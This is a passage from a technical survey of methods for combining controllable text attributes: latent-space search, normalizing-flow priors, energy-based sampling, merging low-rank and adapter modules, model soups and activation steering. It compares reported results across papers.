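Gu and colleagues compared the search with other systems on their 1,400-text test. The "spread" column gives the standard deviation of the average across the eight combinations of attributes.

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Average | Spread | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% | 10.9 | 28.4 |
| GeDi | 76.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 81.4% | 14.7 | 116.6 |
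| Contrastive prefixes, semi-supervised | 74.4% | 76.9% | 92.7% | 81.3% | 16.5 | 31.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes, concatenated | 67.3% | 71.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 18.5 | 54.6 |

Human raters also scored the search's texts higher than GeDi's on a five-point scale: 3.47 versus 2.96 for sentiment, and 3.69 versus 3.08 for fluency.

The gain was largest where the prefixes had failed. On requests for positive business text, the search succeeded 87.6% of the time on sentiment, 91.7% on topic and 98.1% on non-toxicity. At least 77.4% of the texts must have had all three attributes, even if no text failed on more than one, compared with at most 41.7% for the semi-supervised contrastive prefixes. The search did less well on positive world news, where it got the topic right in only 58.0% of texts, compared with 61.4% for GeDi and 64.8% for the contrastive prefixes.

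These comparisons involve systems that differ in many ways. Varying *K* isolates the choice of point, because the encoder, the latent space and the decoder all stay the same:

| *K* | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70.5% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.7% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 80.7% |
| 500 | 83.5% | 81.5% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| 200 | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% |
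| 150 | 79.2% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 71.5% | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 77.7% | 91.1% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 63.1% | 80.9% | 92.4% | 78.8% |

Each attribute has at most 5,000 training sentences, so setting *K* = 5,000 amounts to interpolating between the centers. Reducing *K* to 200 added 11.9 points, which is good evidence that the centers are a poor guide to the intersection. The *K* = 5,000 score is also close to the 77.2% for concatenated prefixes. This fits Gu and colleagues' view that concatenating prefixes is a form of interpolation, although concatenated prefixes average inside each attention head and not in a latent space.

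Below *K* = 200, the results fluctuate. Gu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training data, which matters more when the search relies on a few sentences. The sudden drop from 87.4% at *K* = 200 to 84.0% at *K* = 150 may instead come from tuning. If they kept the weights they had tuned for *K* = 200, every other value was at a disadvantage, and the tuning would account for some of the 11.9 points.

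### Reshaping the space so that averaging works

The search handles irregular regions by following individual sentences. The same researchers later tried to make the regions regular with PriorControl, a method described in *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022). PriorControl keeps the existing latent space and adds a normalizing flow, a network made of invertible steps. The flow maps each latent vector $x$ to a vector $z$ of the same length, and can map $z$ back to exactly $x$. Training adjusts the flow until the sentences of each attribute form a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in the new space, called the prior space.

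A logarithm does something similar on a line. Suppose A's sentences lie at 1, 10 and 100, and B's at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The means are 37 and 3,700, and their midpoint, about 1,870, is far beyond every A sentence. After taking logarithms to base 10, A's sentences lie at 0, 1 and 2, and B's at 2, 3 and 4. The means are then 1 and 3, and their midpoint is 2. This maps back to 100, where both attributes have a sentence.

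The flow learns such a map for 768 dimensions and all eight attributes at once. Write $F$ for the map, $p(x\mid a)$ for the density of attribute $a$ in the latent space, and $\pi(z\mid a)$ for its density in the prior space. Then

$$z=F(x),\qquad p(x\mid a)=\pi(z\mid a)\,\left|\det\frac{dF}{dx}\right|,\qquad \pi(z\mid a)=\mathcal N(\mu_a,\sigma_a^2).$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches the space around $x$. Training maximizes

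$$\sum_{(x,a)}\left[\log\pi(F(x)\mid a)+\log\left|\det\frac{dF}{dx}\right|\right]$$

over the labeled sentences. The term $\log\pi$ alone would reward a map that squeezed every sentence onto its attribute's center. Squeezing makes the determinant small, so the other term penalizes it. As in the search, each sentence needs just one label.

To generate text, the program draws a point from each requested attribute's Gaussian, takes a weighted average, and maps the result back to the latent space. Averaging makes sense in the Gaussians' space because two round Gaussians of equal width have equal density along a flat boundary halfway between their centers, and on that boundary both are densest at the midpoint. The trained Gaussians are nearly round, with standard deviations between 0.73 and 0.89 in every dimension.

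### What the map guarantees

The paper proves three properties meant to ensure that control in the prior space carries over to the latent space. All three follow from the density formula, because the determinant at a given point is the same positive number for every attribute.

"Attribute preservation" means that a point with positive density for an attribute in the prior space also has positive density for it in the latent space. This property holds but guarantees very little, because a Gaussian's density is positive everywhere, so every point has every attribute by that definition. In practice, control depends on sampling where the density is high, so when the program combines attributes, it also shrinks the random spread around each center to between 10% and 50% of its trained size.

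"Intersection invertibility" concerns points where several attributes have equal density. If "positive" and "business" are equally dense at $z$, they are equally dense at the corresponding $x$. But the center of the intersection, the point where the weaker of the two densities is highest, need not map to the center in the other space, because the determinant varies from point to point and can move the peak. In the logarithm example, suppose each attribute has a Gaussian with variance 2/3, the variance of its three logarithms. The center in the prior space is 2, which maps back to 100. But in the original space the weaker density peaks at about 29, because the sentences are packed more closely there.

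"Inequality maintenance" means that if a point is denser under "positive" than under "negative" in one space, the same holds in the other. Shifting the average toward the positive center should therefore make the text more positive, and it roughly did. As the weight on "positive" rose from 0 to 1, the share of positive texts rose from 0.8% to 86.3%. But with equal weights only 33.6% of the texts were positive, and it took a weight of 0.6 to make half of them positive. Inequality maintenance is a guarantee about the flow's density estimates, not about the text the decoder writes.

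The method also assumes that one smooth map can make every attribute's region round. This can't be exactly true for an attribute like world news, which has a separate cluster, because a continuous invertible map can't join two separate regions. It can only squeeze the gap between them into a thin strip, and a point drawn from that strip would map back to an empty part of the latent space.

### PriorControl's results

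PriorControl reached an average success of 89.9% in the same three-aspect test, 2.5 points more than the search, with a perplexity of 34.7. A version that optimizes the point reached 92.2% with a perplexity of 29.6. It starts from the weighted average and moves toward higher density under all the requested attributes, with a penalty on differences between those densities. Removing the penalty lowered average success by only 0.4 points, so the prior space does seem to have a simple shape.

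The averages conceal a large difference between combinations. These are the success rates on sentiment and topic for two of the eight:

| Request | Intersection search | PriorControl | PriorControl, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, world, non-toxic | 69.7% and 71.7% | 94.6% and 90.2% | 97.9% and 98.3% |
| Positive, business, non-toxic | 87.6% and 91.7% | 65.6% and 72.5% | 74.2% and 73.1% |

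For positive business text, PriorControl did worse than the search it was meant to improve on. At most 65.6% of its texts had all three attributes, or 73.1% with optimization, compared with at least 77.4% of the search's texts. The researchers suspect that the flow modeled the business sentences poorly. The search works directly from the sentences, so it doesn't depend on such a model.

PriorControl also needed hand-tuning. For this request, the weights of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity were 20:26:0.2, so non-toxicity received less than 1% of the total weight. The researchers allowed up to ten trials for each combination.

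### Summing an energy over attributes

Two other methods use classifiers to find the point. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (2022) introduced LatentOps to combine many operations on text, such as editing a sentence's sentiment or generating a new sentence, without a slow search through possible wordings. *MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) built on LatentOps to control several aspects of a text at once.

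Both start from a variational autoencoder, which is trained with a penalty that pulls its latent vectors toward a single standard Gaussian so that they fill a compact region without large holes. MacLaSa uses 128-dimensional vectors, adds the classification and gap losses described earlier, and trains the GPT-2 decoder instead of leaving it fixed. Ding and colleagues then freeze the space and train a small classifier on it for each aspect.

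The classifiers define an energy, a number that is low when a point suits the request:

$$E(\mathbf a\mid z)=\sum_n\lambda_n E_n(a_n\mid z),\qquad E_n(a_n\mid z)=-\log p(a_n\mid z).$$

Here $z$ is a point in the autoencoder's latent space, $a_n$ is the attribute requested for aspect $n$, and $\lambda_n$ is a weight, which Ding and colleagues again tuned by hand. Adding energies is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, assuming the attributes are independent. With both weights at 1, a point that is 90% likely to be positive and 50% likely to be about business has an energy of 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. A point at 70% on both has a lower energy, 0.71, so the method favors this more balanced point.

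The aim is to draw points whose density is proportional to $p(z)\,e^{-E(\mathbf a\mid z)}$, where $p(z)$ is the standard Gaussian. The method does this with an ordinary differential equation, which specifies how a point should move at each moment. In its general form, the equation contains a term from the Gaussian and a term from the energy:

$$dz=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\bigl[z-\nabla_zE(\mathbf a\mid z)+\nabla_z\log p(z)\bigr]dt .$$

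For a standard Gaussian, $\nabla_z\log p(z)=-z$, which cancels the $z$ in front. What remains is

$$dz=\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\nabla_zE(\mathbf a\mid z)\,dt .$$

Time runs backward from $T$ to 0, so $dt$ is negative and the point moves toward lower energy. The schedule $\beta(t)$ makes the point move fast at first and slowly at the end.

After the cancellation, only the classifiers move the point. The equation has no term that returns it to the region where the decoder was trained if it leaves, the same weakness Bing and Shao found in classifier inversion. To keep it there, MacLaSa relies on a good starting point and a limited running time.

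Suppose a single classifier's log-odds for "positive" equal $z$, so $z=0$ means a probability of 50%. With MacLaSa's schedule, in which $\beta$ falls from 20 to 0.1 as time runs from 1 to 0, a point that starts at $z=0$ ends near 1.5, or 82%. Doubling $\beta$ throughout would move it to about 2.2. If the process continued, the point would keep moving, but more and more slowly.

Ding and colleagues trained a small generator to imitate the encoder's vectors, which don't perfectly match the standard Gaussian, and used its outputs as starting points. Starting from the Gaussian instead lowered joint success from 58.2% to 37.8%. Using the generator's points without moving them downhill gave 13.2%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy steps downhill, reached only 26.9%.

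Experiments in the PriorControl paper also suggest that classifiers are a weak guide to where an attribute's sentences lie. Moving points by a classifier energy in the latent space of Gu and colleagues barely changed success on single attributes, from 88.2% to 89.2% for sentiment and from 89.7% to 89.6% for topic. In the prior space, the same approach lowered sentiment success by one point and raised topic success by about three. Following the density of each attribute's Gaussian instead gave 99.8% success for sentiment and 99.6% for topic, though the texts became less varied. The researchers explain that a classifier is unreliable in most of the space.

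Density estimates haven't fixed classifier inversion on newer models. Even when Bing and Shao guided it with a normalizing flow, it did worse than the average vector predicted from the labels. But their training reviews had labels for every aspect, so they could average texts that already combined attributes. When each sentence has only one label, a method can't compute that average and has to find the intersection another way.

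### MacLaSa's results and speed

Ding and colleagues tested two aspects, sentiment and topic. For each combination, they generated 50 texts from each of 15 openings, and they report joint success.

| Method | Joint success | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLaSa | 59.2% | 28.2 | 0.10 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 53.0% | 52.6 | 0.59 |
| Intersection search | 49.8% | 12.5 | 0.04 |
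| LatentOps | 44.4% | 26.1 | 0.10 |
| *Plug and Play Language Models* | 18.1% | 25.6 | 40.56 |

MacLaSa beat the contrastive prefixes by 6.2 points and was nearly six times as fast. Latent-space methods are fast because they find the point before writing and then generate text as usual, whereas *Plug and Play Language Models* computes classifier gradients at every token. The search is fastest because it can reuse the same few points for every text with the same request, but this also makes its texts repetitive. For negative sports text, it repeatedly produced sentences like "The horse is bad."

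Much of MacLaSa's advantage over LatentOps may come from the gap loss. LatentOps does little to correct for differences between datasets, and removing the gap loss from MacLaSa lowered its joint success to 51.2%. In the PriorControl paper's three-aspect test, LatentOps likewise did reasonably well on sentiment (82.9%) but poorly on topic (67.6%). However, adding an attribute to MacLaSa's shared space requires retraining the whole autoencoder.

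Ding and colleagues' result for the intersection search is hard to reconcile with the original one. In the original test, 86.7% of texts had the right sentiment and 84.8% had the right topic, so at least 71.5% must have had both, but Ding and colleagues measured 49.8%. For negative business text, the original rates were 99.9% and 96.7%, while the new joint rate was 26.1%. The two tests used different classifiers and training samples, and the hand-tuned weights may not have suited the new setting.

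The sentiment classifier could explain part of the difference. Ding and colleagues trained theirs on film reviews, so it may not reliably label a gloomy news story as negative. MacLaSa averaged about 77% on the four positive combinations and 43% on the four negative ones, and LatentOps and the search showed a similar imbalance. Lorandi and Belz re-tested twelve systems, including the search and PriorControl, and also found that most did worse than originally reported.

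## Adding adapters and low-rank weight updates together

Low-rank updates and adapters are separate modules, like prefixes, so there is no shared latent space to retrain. Unlike prefixes, they don't compete for attention, and their changes to a layer add up. This makes them easier to combine than prefixes, but combining them still weakens control over the attributes a good deal.

### What each module adds to a layer

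A weight matrix $W$ turns a layer's input $x$ into $Wx$. A low-rank update changes this to $(W+BA)x$, where $A$ picks out a few features of the input and $B$ determines what the layer adds for each. The number of features is called the rank. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about 1.05 million numbers. At rank 17, $A$ and $B$ together contain 34,816, about 3% as many.

An adapter is a small network with a narrow middle layer. It computes $Uf(Dx)$, where $D$ and $U$ are thin matrices and $f$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A parallel adapter runs alongside an existing part of a model layer and adds its result to that part's output. A program can add $BA$ to $W$ once, before generation, so a low-rank update requires no extra computation during generation. An adapter can't be merged into $W$ this way because $f$ is nonlinear.

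### Adding the updates or averaging their factors

To combine two low-rank updates, a program can stack their ranks, placing the $B$ matrices side by side and the $A$ matrices one above the other:

$$\begin{bmatrix}B_1&B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix}=B_1A_1+B_2A_2 .$$

Adding the two updates to a layer's weights gives exactly the same result as running both modules separately and adding their outputs. A weighted merge multiplies each update by a factor $\lambda_i$, so the layer's matrix becomes $W+\sum_i\lambda_iB_iA_i$. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) treats plain addition, with every factor at 1, as the default.

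Averaging the matrices $A$ and $B$ themselves keeps the rank from growing, but it gives something else:

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\tfrac14\left(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\right).$$

The last two products are cross terms, which neither module learned. $B_1A_2$ responds to the features of the second module with the output of the first. Take two updates of rank one:

$$B_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B_2=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

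Adding the updates and averaging their factors then give, respectively,

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac14\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the sum adds (1, 0) to the layer's output, all of it from the first module. The averaged factors add (0.25, 0.25), so half of the change is in the second coordinate, which the first module never changes. For the input (1, −1), the sum adds (1, −1) and the averaged factors add nothing.

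The cross terms are also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both $B_2$ and $A_2$ leaves their product unchanged, so training could end with either version. But the reversal also flips the signs of the cross terms, and the input (1, 0) now gives (0.25, −0.25).

Unequal weights make the distortion worse for the module with the smaller weight. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which merges modules for grading answers, points out that weights of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ on the factors become $\lambda^2$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$ on the updates. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the updates enter at 0.49 and 0.09, and each cross term at 0.21. Multiplying out each update before merging avoids this, as does stacking the factors along the rank dimension. *LoRI* (2025), a method designed to make low-rank updates easier to merge, reports that stacking reduces interference,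 though it describes the cross terms' effect as typically minor.

### When one update leaves another's inputs alone

Even when two modules are added exactly, the second changes the layer's output on the first module's inputs unless its own contribution there is zero. For an input $h$, this requires $B_2A_2h=0$, which holds whenever $A_2h=0$. In the example, the second module has no effect on (1, 0).

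*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) tries to keep the second module from changing a layer's outputs on the first task. It collects the layer's inputs on that task as the rows of a matrix $H_1$. Ideally $A_2H_1^\top$ would be zero, but real inputs vary in too many directions, so the method chooses $A_2$ to make the product as small as possible before training the second module. $A_2$ then responds mainly to directions in which the first task's inputs vary little, while $B_2$ can still be trained.

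Having modules ignore each other's inputs suits a model that translates one text and solves an equation in the next, but it suits attribute control much less well. A positive text about business needs both modules to act on the same tokens, so a "business" module that ignored every input to the "positive" module would have no effect on that text.

When modules control different attributes, it makes more sense to keep their outputs apart. If $(B_1A_1)^\top B_2A_2=0$, the changes that two modules make to a layer's output are always perpendicular. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) gets close to this by training only certain rows, columns and diagonal entries of a weight matrix. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a way to make the two outputs exactly perpendicular. With equal shares, the method randomly assigns each number in the layer's output to one of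 the two modules with equal probability. Only that module may change the number, and the method doubles its contribution to make up for the numbers assigned to the other module.

As with prefixes, though, the two modules can still affect each other in later layers.

### Exact addition in a translation test

Huang and colleagues also tested low-rank updates and parallel adapters in their translation experiment, which combined separately trained modules for keywords and tense. They used mBART-large, a multilingual model, and trained on 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences.

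| Method | Trained numbers per module | Average success, one aspect at a time | Average success, both | Loss in points | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 2.43 million | 84.3% | 25.5% | 58.8 | 36.3 |
| Parallel adapters | 2.33 million | 87.7% | 58.2% | 29.5 | 15.5 |
| Low-rank updates | 2.51 million | 86.1% | 62.5% | 23.7 | 11.2 |
| Prompt-tuning | 0.10 million | 78.1% | 72.9% | 5.2 | 1.2 |

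When combined, low-rank updates lost less than half as much control as prefixes of the same size. They still performed worse than prompt-tuning, which they had outperformed when used alone. Control over keywords fell the most. With low-rank updates, success on keywords fell from 87.9% to 50.8%, while success on tense fell from 84.3% to 74.2%.

Huang and colleagues concatenated the modules, which for low-rank updates should mean stacking the ranks. If so, cross terms can't explain the loss.

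Adding the modules may count the change needed for translation twice. mBART-large was pre-trained to restore corrupted text, so each module presumably had to learn to translate as well as to control its aspect. If the updates are $S+D_1$ and $S+D_2$, where $S$ is the change both need for translation and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are specific to keywords and tense, their sum is $2S+D_1+D_2$. The translation change is then twice as large as the one each module learned to work with. Averaging gives $S+\tfrac12D_1+\tfrac12D_2$, which keeps the translation change at the right size but halves the changes for keywords and tense. One could get the desired $S+D_1+D_2$ by training a third module on translation alone and subtracting its update from the sum, much as Focused Prefix Tuning uses a general prefix.

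### Sentiment and topic on newer models

*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested low-rank updates on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One module handles all the sentiments and another handles all the topics, and a tag in the prompt names the requested attribute. The table shows joint success on openings from outside the training data.

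| Modules in use | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Sentiment only | 25.7% | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Topic only | 22.6% | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| Both, outputs summed | 23.9% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Both, outputs averaged | 22.3% | 25.9% | 22.7% |

Summing two modules beat using the better one alone by at most 0.3 points, and on two of the three models it did worse. Each module also interfered with the other when the request concerned only one aspect. On Llama 3.1, loading the topic module lowered average success on sentiment from 77.9% to 70.1%, and loading the sentiment module lowered success on topic from 55.0% to 47.6%. The prompts may have contributed, since a request for both attributes has two tags and each module had trained on prompts with one.

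Lorandi and Belz's results justify their description of these modules' composability as "astonishing" only when the modules control the same aspect. On Llama 3.1, summing three sentiment modules, each trained on different reviews, gave 94.7% success on the kinds of text they had been trained on, compared with 92.7% for one module trained on all the data. When modules have similar effects, double counting just makes the shared effect stronger, which may be all that happened here.

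They also report that averaging weights generally works less well than summing outputs, but that comparison is hard to interpret. By their formulas, averaging the weights is identical to averaging the outputs when all modules have the same scale, as these do. The scores still differ, so the program may have averaged the low-rank factors instead, which would produce cross terms. On both Llama models, averaging the module for SST-2 (short review sentences) with the IMDb module also gave exactly the same scores on five of six test sets as averaging it with the Yelp module. That would be very unlikely if both modules in each pair had contributed.

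### What personality updates have in common

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) provides better evidence for a shared component. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of five personality traits, such as extraversion. They subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned copy, which gave ten updates. They measured the resulting personality on a scale from 1 to 5, using a questionnaire and a GPT model to grade the answers.

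Subtracting the "low openness" update from the original model lowered openness from 4.24 to 3.44, whereas it should have raised openness if the update contained only that trait. Scores fell in the same way for all five traits, although Sun and colleagues describe them as rising. Some answers contained disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The subtraction evidently removed part of the model's ability to converse in character, which all the updates shared. The updates also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.3.

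With one update added at a time, the correlation between its strength and the questionnaire score was above 0.9. With five at once, the average correlation was 0.58. That comparison probably overstates the interference, because the five-trait test used a narrower range of strengths, which lowers a correlation even if nothing interferes. Strengths ran up to 2.0 for single traits but only up to 0.4 for five, because the model followed instructions less well once the strengths added up to more than 2.0.

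### Resolving conflicts between updates

TIES-Merging resolves conflicts between updates that change the same weight in opposite directions. It sets each update's smallest changes to zero, chooses the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. For example, if three updates change a weight by +4, +3 and −2, the plain average is 1.67, while TIES-Merging discards the −2 and gets 3.5.

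DARE removes weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it removes half the changes from each update, a change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8. When two updates both changed the same weight, both changes remain only a quarter of the time.

Sun and colleagues found that TIES made almost no difference for the five personality traits, which makes sense if the main problem was a component on which the updates agree. DARE raised the average correlation from 0.575 to 0.646, but it is less clear why, because the pruned updates still add up to the same total on average. Describing the traits in a prompt gave a correlation of 0.834. When they measured the language of short self-descriptions instead, DARE and prompting were about equal, at 0.304 and 0.289.

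Other remedies work with directions rather than single weights. A singular value decomposition splits an update into pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and adds one output direction with a certain strength. TSVM keeps the strongest pieces of each update, makes the directions from different updates perpendicular, and then adds the pieces together. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) also makes already trained low-rank updates more nearly perpendicular, without using their training data, and reports that accuracy after merging rose as the updates came closer to perpendicular. The accuracy was measured on separate tasks, so the result doesn't show that two attributes would appear together in one text.

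### Letting the input set the weights

All these merges are fixed before generation. A router instead computes a weight for each module from the current input:

$$h=Wx+\sum_i g_i(x)\,B_iA_ix .$$

For each input, *LoRA on the Go* (2025) combines the outputs of the 20 most relevant low-rank updates from a large collection. Unrelated updates get weights near zero, and the paper's benchmark results suggest that destructive interference isn't a major problem.

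A router avoids interference mainly by switching modules off, which doesn't help when the user wants both attributes. It could still help by varying the modules' strengths within a text, for instance by giving the "positive" module more weight when the model is about to choose an adjective. A trained router or fusion layer would have to learn when to do this, and the obvious training data is text with both attributes, which training the modules separately was meant to make unnecessary.

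### Interpolating between models trained on preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People want different things from an answer, so there may be several reward models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate copy of the model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the copies' weights:

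$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad\sum_i\lambda_i=1 .$$

Because the factors add up to one, anything that all the copies learned stays at its original strength. The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as high on every reward as the copies do on average. For example, if one copy scores 10 on completeness and 2 on accuracy and the other scores the reverse, the model halfway between them should score at least 6 on both. This isn't guaranteed for a nonlinear network. Rame and colleagues prove that it holds approximately in a simplified case where the copies stay close together, and otherwise rely on experiments.

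They tested it with low-rank updates to LLaMA-7b, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. The midpoint condition held, and sliding $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 produced a range of trade-offs. Interpolation needed only two training runs, while joint training on a weighted sum of rewards needs a new run for each trade-off. They compared the two methods by measuring the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Interpolation came close to joint training, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

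Attribute control, though, aims to produce several attributes together rather than trade one off against another. If each copy had just one attribute and the effects were proportional to the weights, the midpoint of two copies would have only half of each attribute.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained two low-rank updates of Llama2-7b for each of five aspects of style (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor), one for each extreme, and mixed all ten. Moving from one extreme of an aspect to the other changed its score smoothly and had little effect on the other aspects, except for related ones such as humor and formality. Most pairs of updates were nearly perpendicular, but those for politeness and humor were less so.

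With equal weights, each aspect gets only a fifth of its full strength, so part of this independence may be due to the small size of the changes. Larger factors would restore the strength, but only up to a point. When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis extrapolated past either of two extremes by more than about the distance between them, perplexity rose sharply and the scores became unpredictable.

### Merging compared with joint training

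In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of preferences that a user might request. Starting from Tulu-7B, they trained six low-rank updates for three pairs of opposing preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a doctoral student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. For each request, they averaged the three updates that matched the user's preferences. For comparison, they trained one model on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt.

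Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged model in 53.0% of direct comparisons, but human judges preferred it in only 43.8%. Judges compared the two answers on each preference separately, and the answer that won more of these comparisons won overall. An answer could therefore win even if it failed to meet one of the three preferences.

Merging had a clearer advantage when Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic. The merged system needed two more training runs, whereas the joint model had to be trained again on all 16 combinations. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the merged system won 59.1% of the time, but Jang and colleagues don't report human judgments for this test.

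*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The training changed all the weights instead of using low-rank updates, but the merging methods are the same. The figures are average relative gains over the original model on the three goals. RESM, the paper's own version of TSVM, gives less weight to changes that look like noise and keeps a different number of pieces in each layer.

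| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, best mixture of data | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Interpolation as in Rewarded Soups | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| DARE | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| TSVM | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

The best merges beat joint training on both models, while simpler ones fell short or did well on only one. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. But on Llama most of the gain came from one test, OR-Bench, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses acceptable requests. The original model scored 27.0, the best jointly trained model 50.1, and RESM 69.3. On SALAD-Bench, which tests for unsafe answers, RESM scored 89.9, below both the original model (91.2) and the jointly trained one (92.1). The jointly trained model also scored slightly higher on helpfulness, while RESM scored higher on honesty. Mistral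 started at 74.7 on OR-Bench and had much less to gain there, which probably explains why every method improved it so little.

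## Adding several steering directions to a model's activations

A steering direction is a simple control module because computing it requires only two averages and no gradient training. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether several directions still work when added together.

### Computing a direction

Researchers call the token's vector, to which each layer adds its output, the residual stream. Steering adds one more vector to it.

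Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, computed a direction for conciseness from 540 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair were the same, except that one ended with a request such as "Be concise." They ran the model on both, recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad d=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha d.$$

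Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations at one layer with and without the request, $h$ is an activation during generation, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Since $d$ has length 1, the strength alone sets the size of the change. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is (2, 0), so $d$ is (1, 0), and a strength of 4 moves an activation from (0, 2) to (4, 2). Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as their subjects.

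Both the layer and the strength need tuning. Kang and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 on Llama models but from 10 to 80 on Qwen models, where the raw differences $v$ were on a different scale. Directions for the output language worked best at the earliest of the four layers tested, while the direction for conciseness usually worked best at the second. At the last layer, language steering failed at every strength tried.

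### When two directions overlap

Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be two directions of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding $\alpha_Ad_A+\alpha_Bd_B$ shifts the activation along the two directions by

$$\alpha_A+c\,\alpha_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha_B+c\,\alpha_A .$$

If $c$ isn't zero, each steering strength also changes the other attribute. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these cosines for directions that control conversational tone, at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

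| Directions A and B | Cosine | Strengths | Shift along A | Shift along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular pair | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 1 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 1 and 3 | −0.35 | 2.55 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1 and 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

In the third row, the "expert" direction more than cancels the "concise" one, so the answer would probably be wordier than with no steering.

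At a single layer, adjusting the strengths corrects for the overlap. Shifting the activation by 1 along both "concise" and "expert" requires setting both strengths to $1/(1+c)=1.82$. The total change then has length 1.91, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular pair, and larger changes are more likely to damage the text.

Another problem is that the longest direction dominates the sum if the directions keep their raw lengths. In a test with personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest direction was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14. Which trait had the longest direction also changed with depth.

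### Why perpendicular directions can still interfere

When $c=0$, neither strength affects the other attribute at that layer, but later computation can still make the attributes interact. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before attention and the feedforward network. Suppose an activation has length 3 and steering adds 4 along a perpendicular direction A. The length becomes 5, so A's component is 0.80 after rescaling to length 1. If steering also adds 4 along B, perpendicular to both, the length becomes 6.4 and A's component after rescaling falls to 0.62. Prefixes that share a softmax dilute each other in a similar way.

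The feedforward network can also respond to the combination of directions A and B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the activation's components along A and B, and suppose one unit computes $\max(0,\,p_A+p_B-1)$. The unit outputs 0 if only one component is 1 and the other is 0. If both are 1, it outputs 1, so later layers receive a signal that neither direction would have produced alone.

Adding each direction at a different layer doesn't prevent interference. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) point out that if one direction is added at layer 10 and another at layer 11, the second is added to activations that the first has already changed. The first direction's effect on the output then also depends on the second.

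### The disagreement over plain addition

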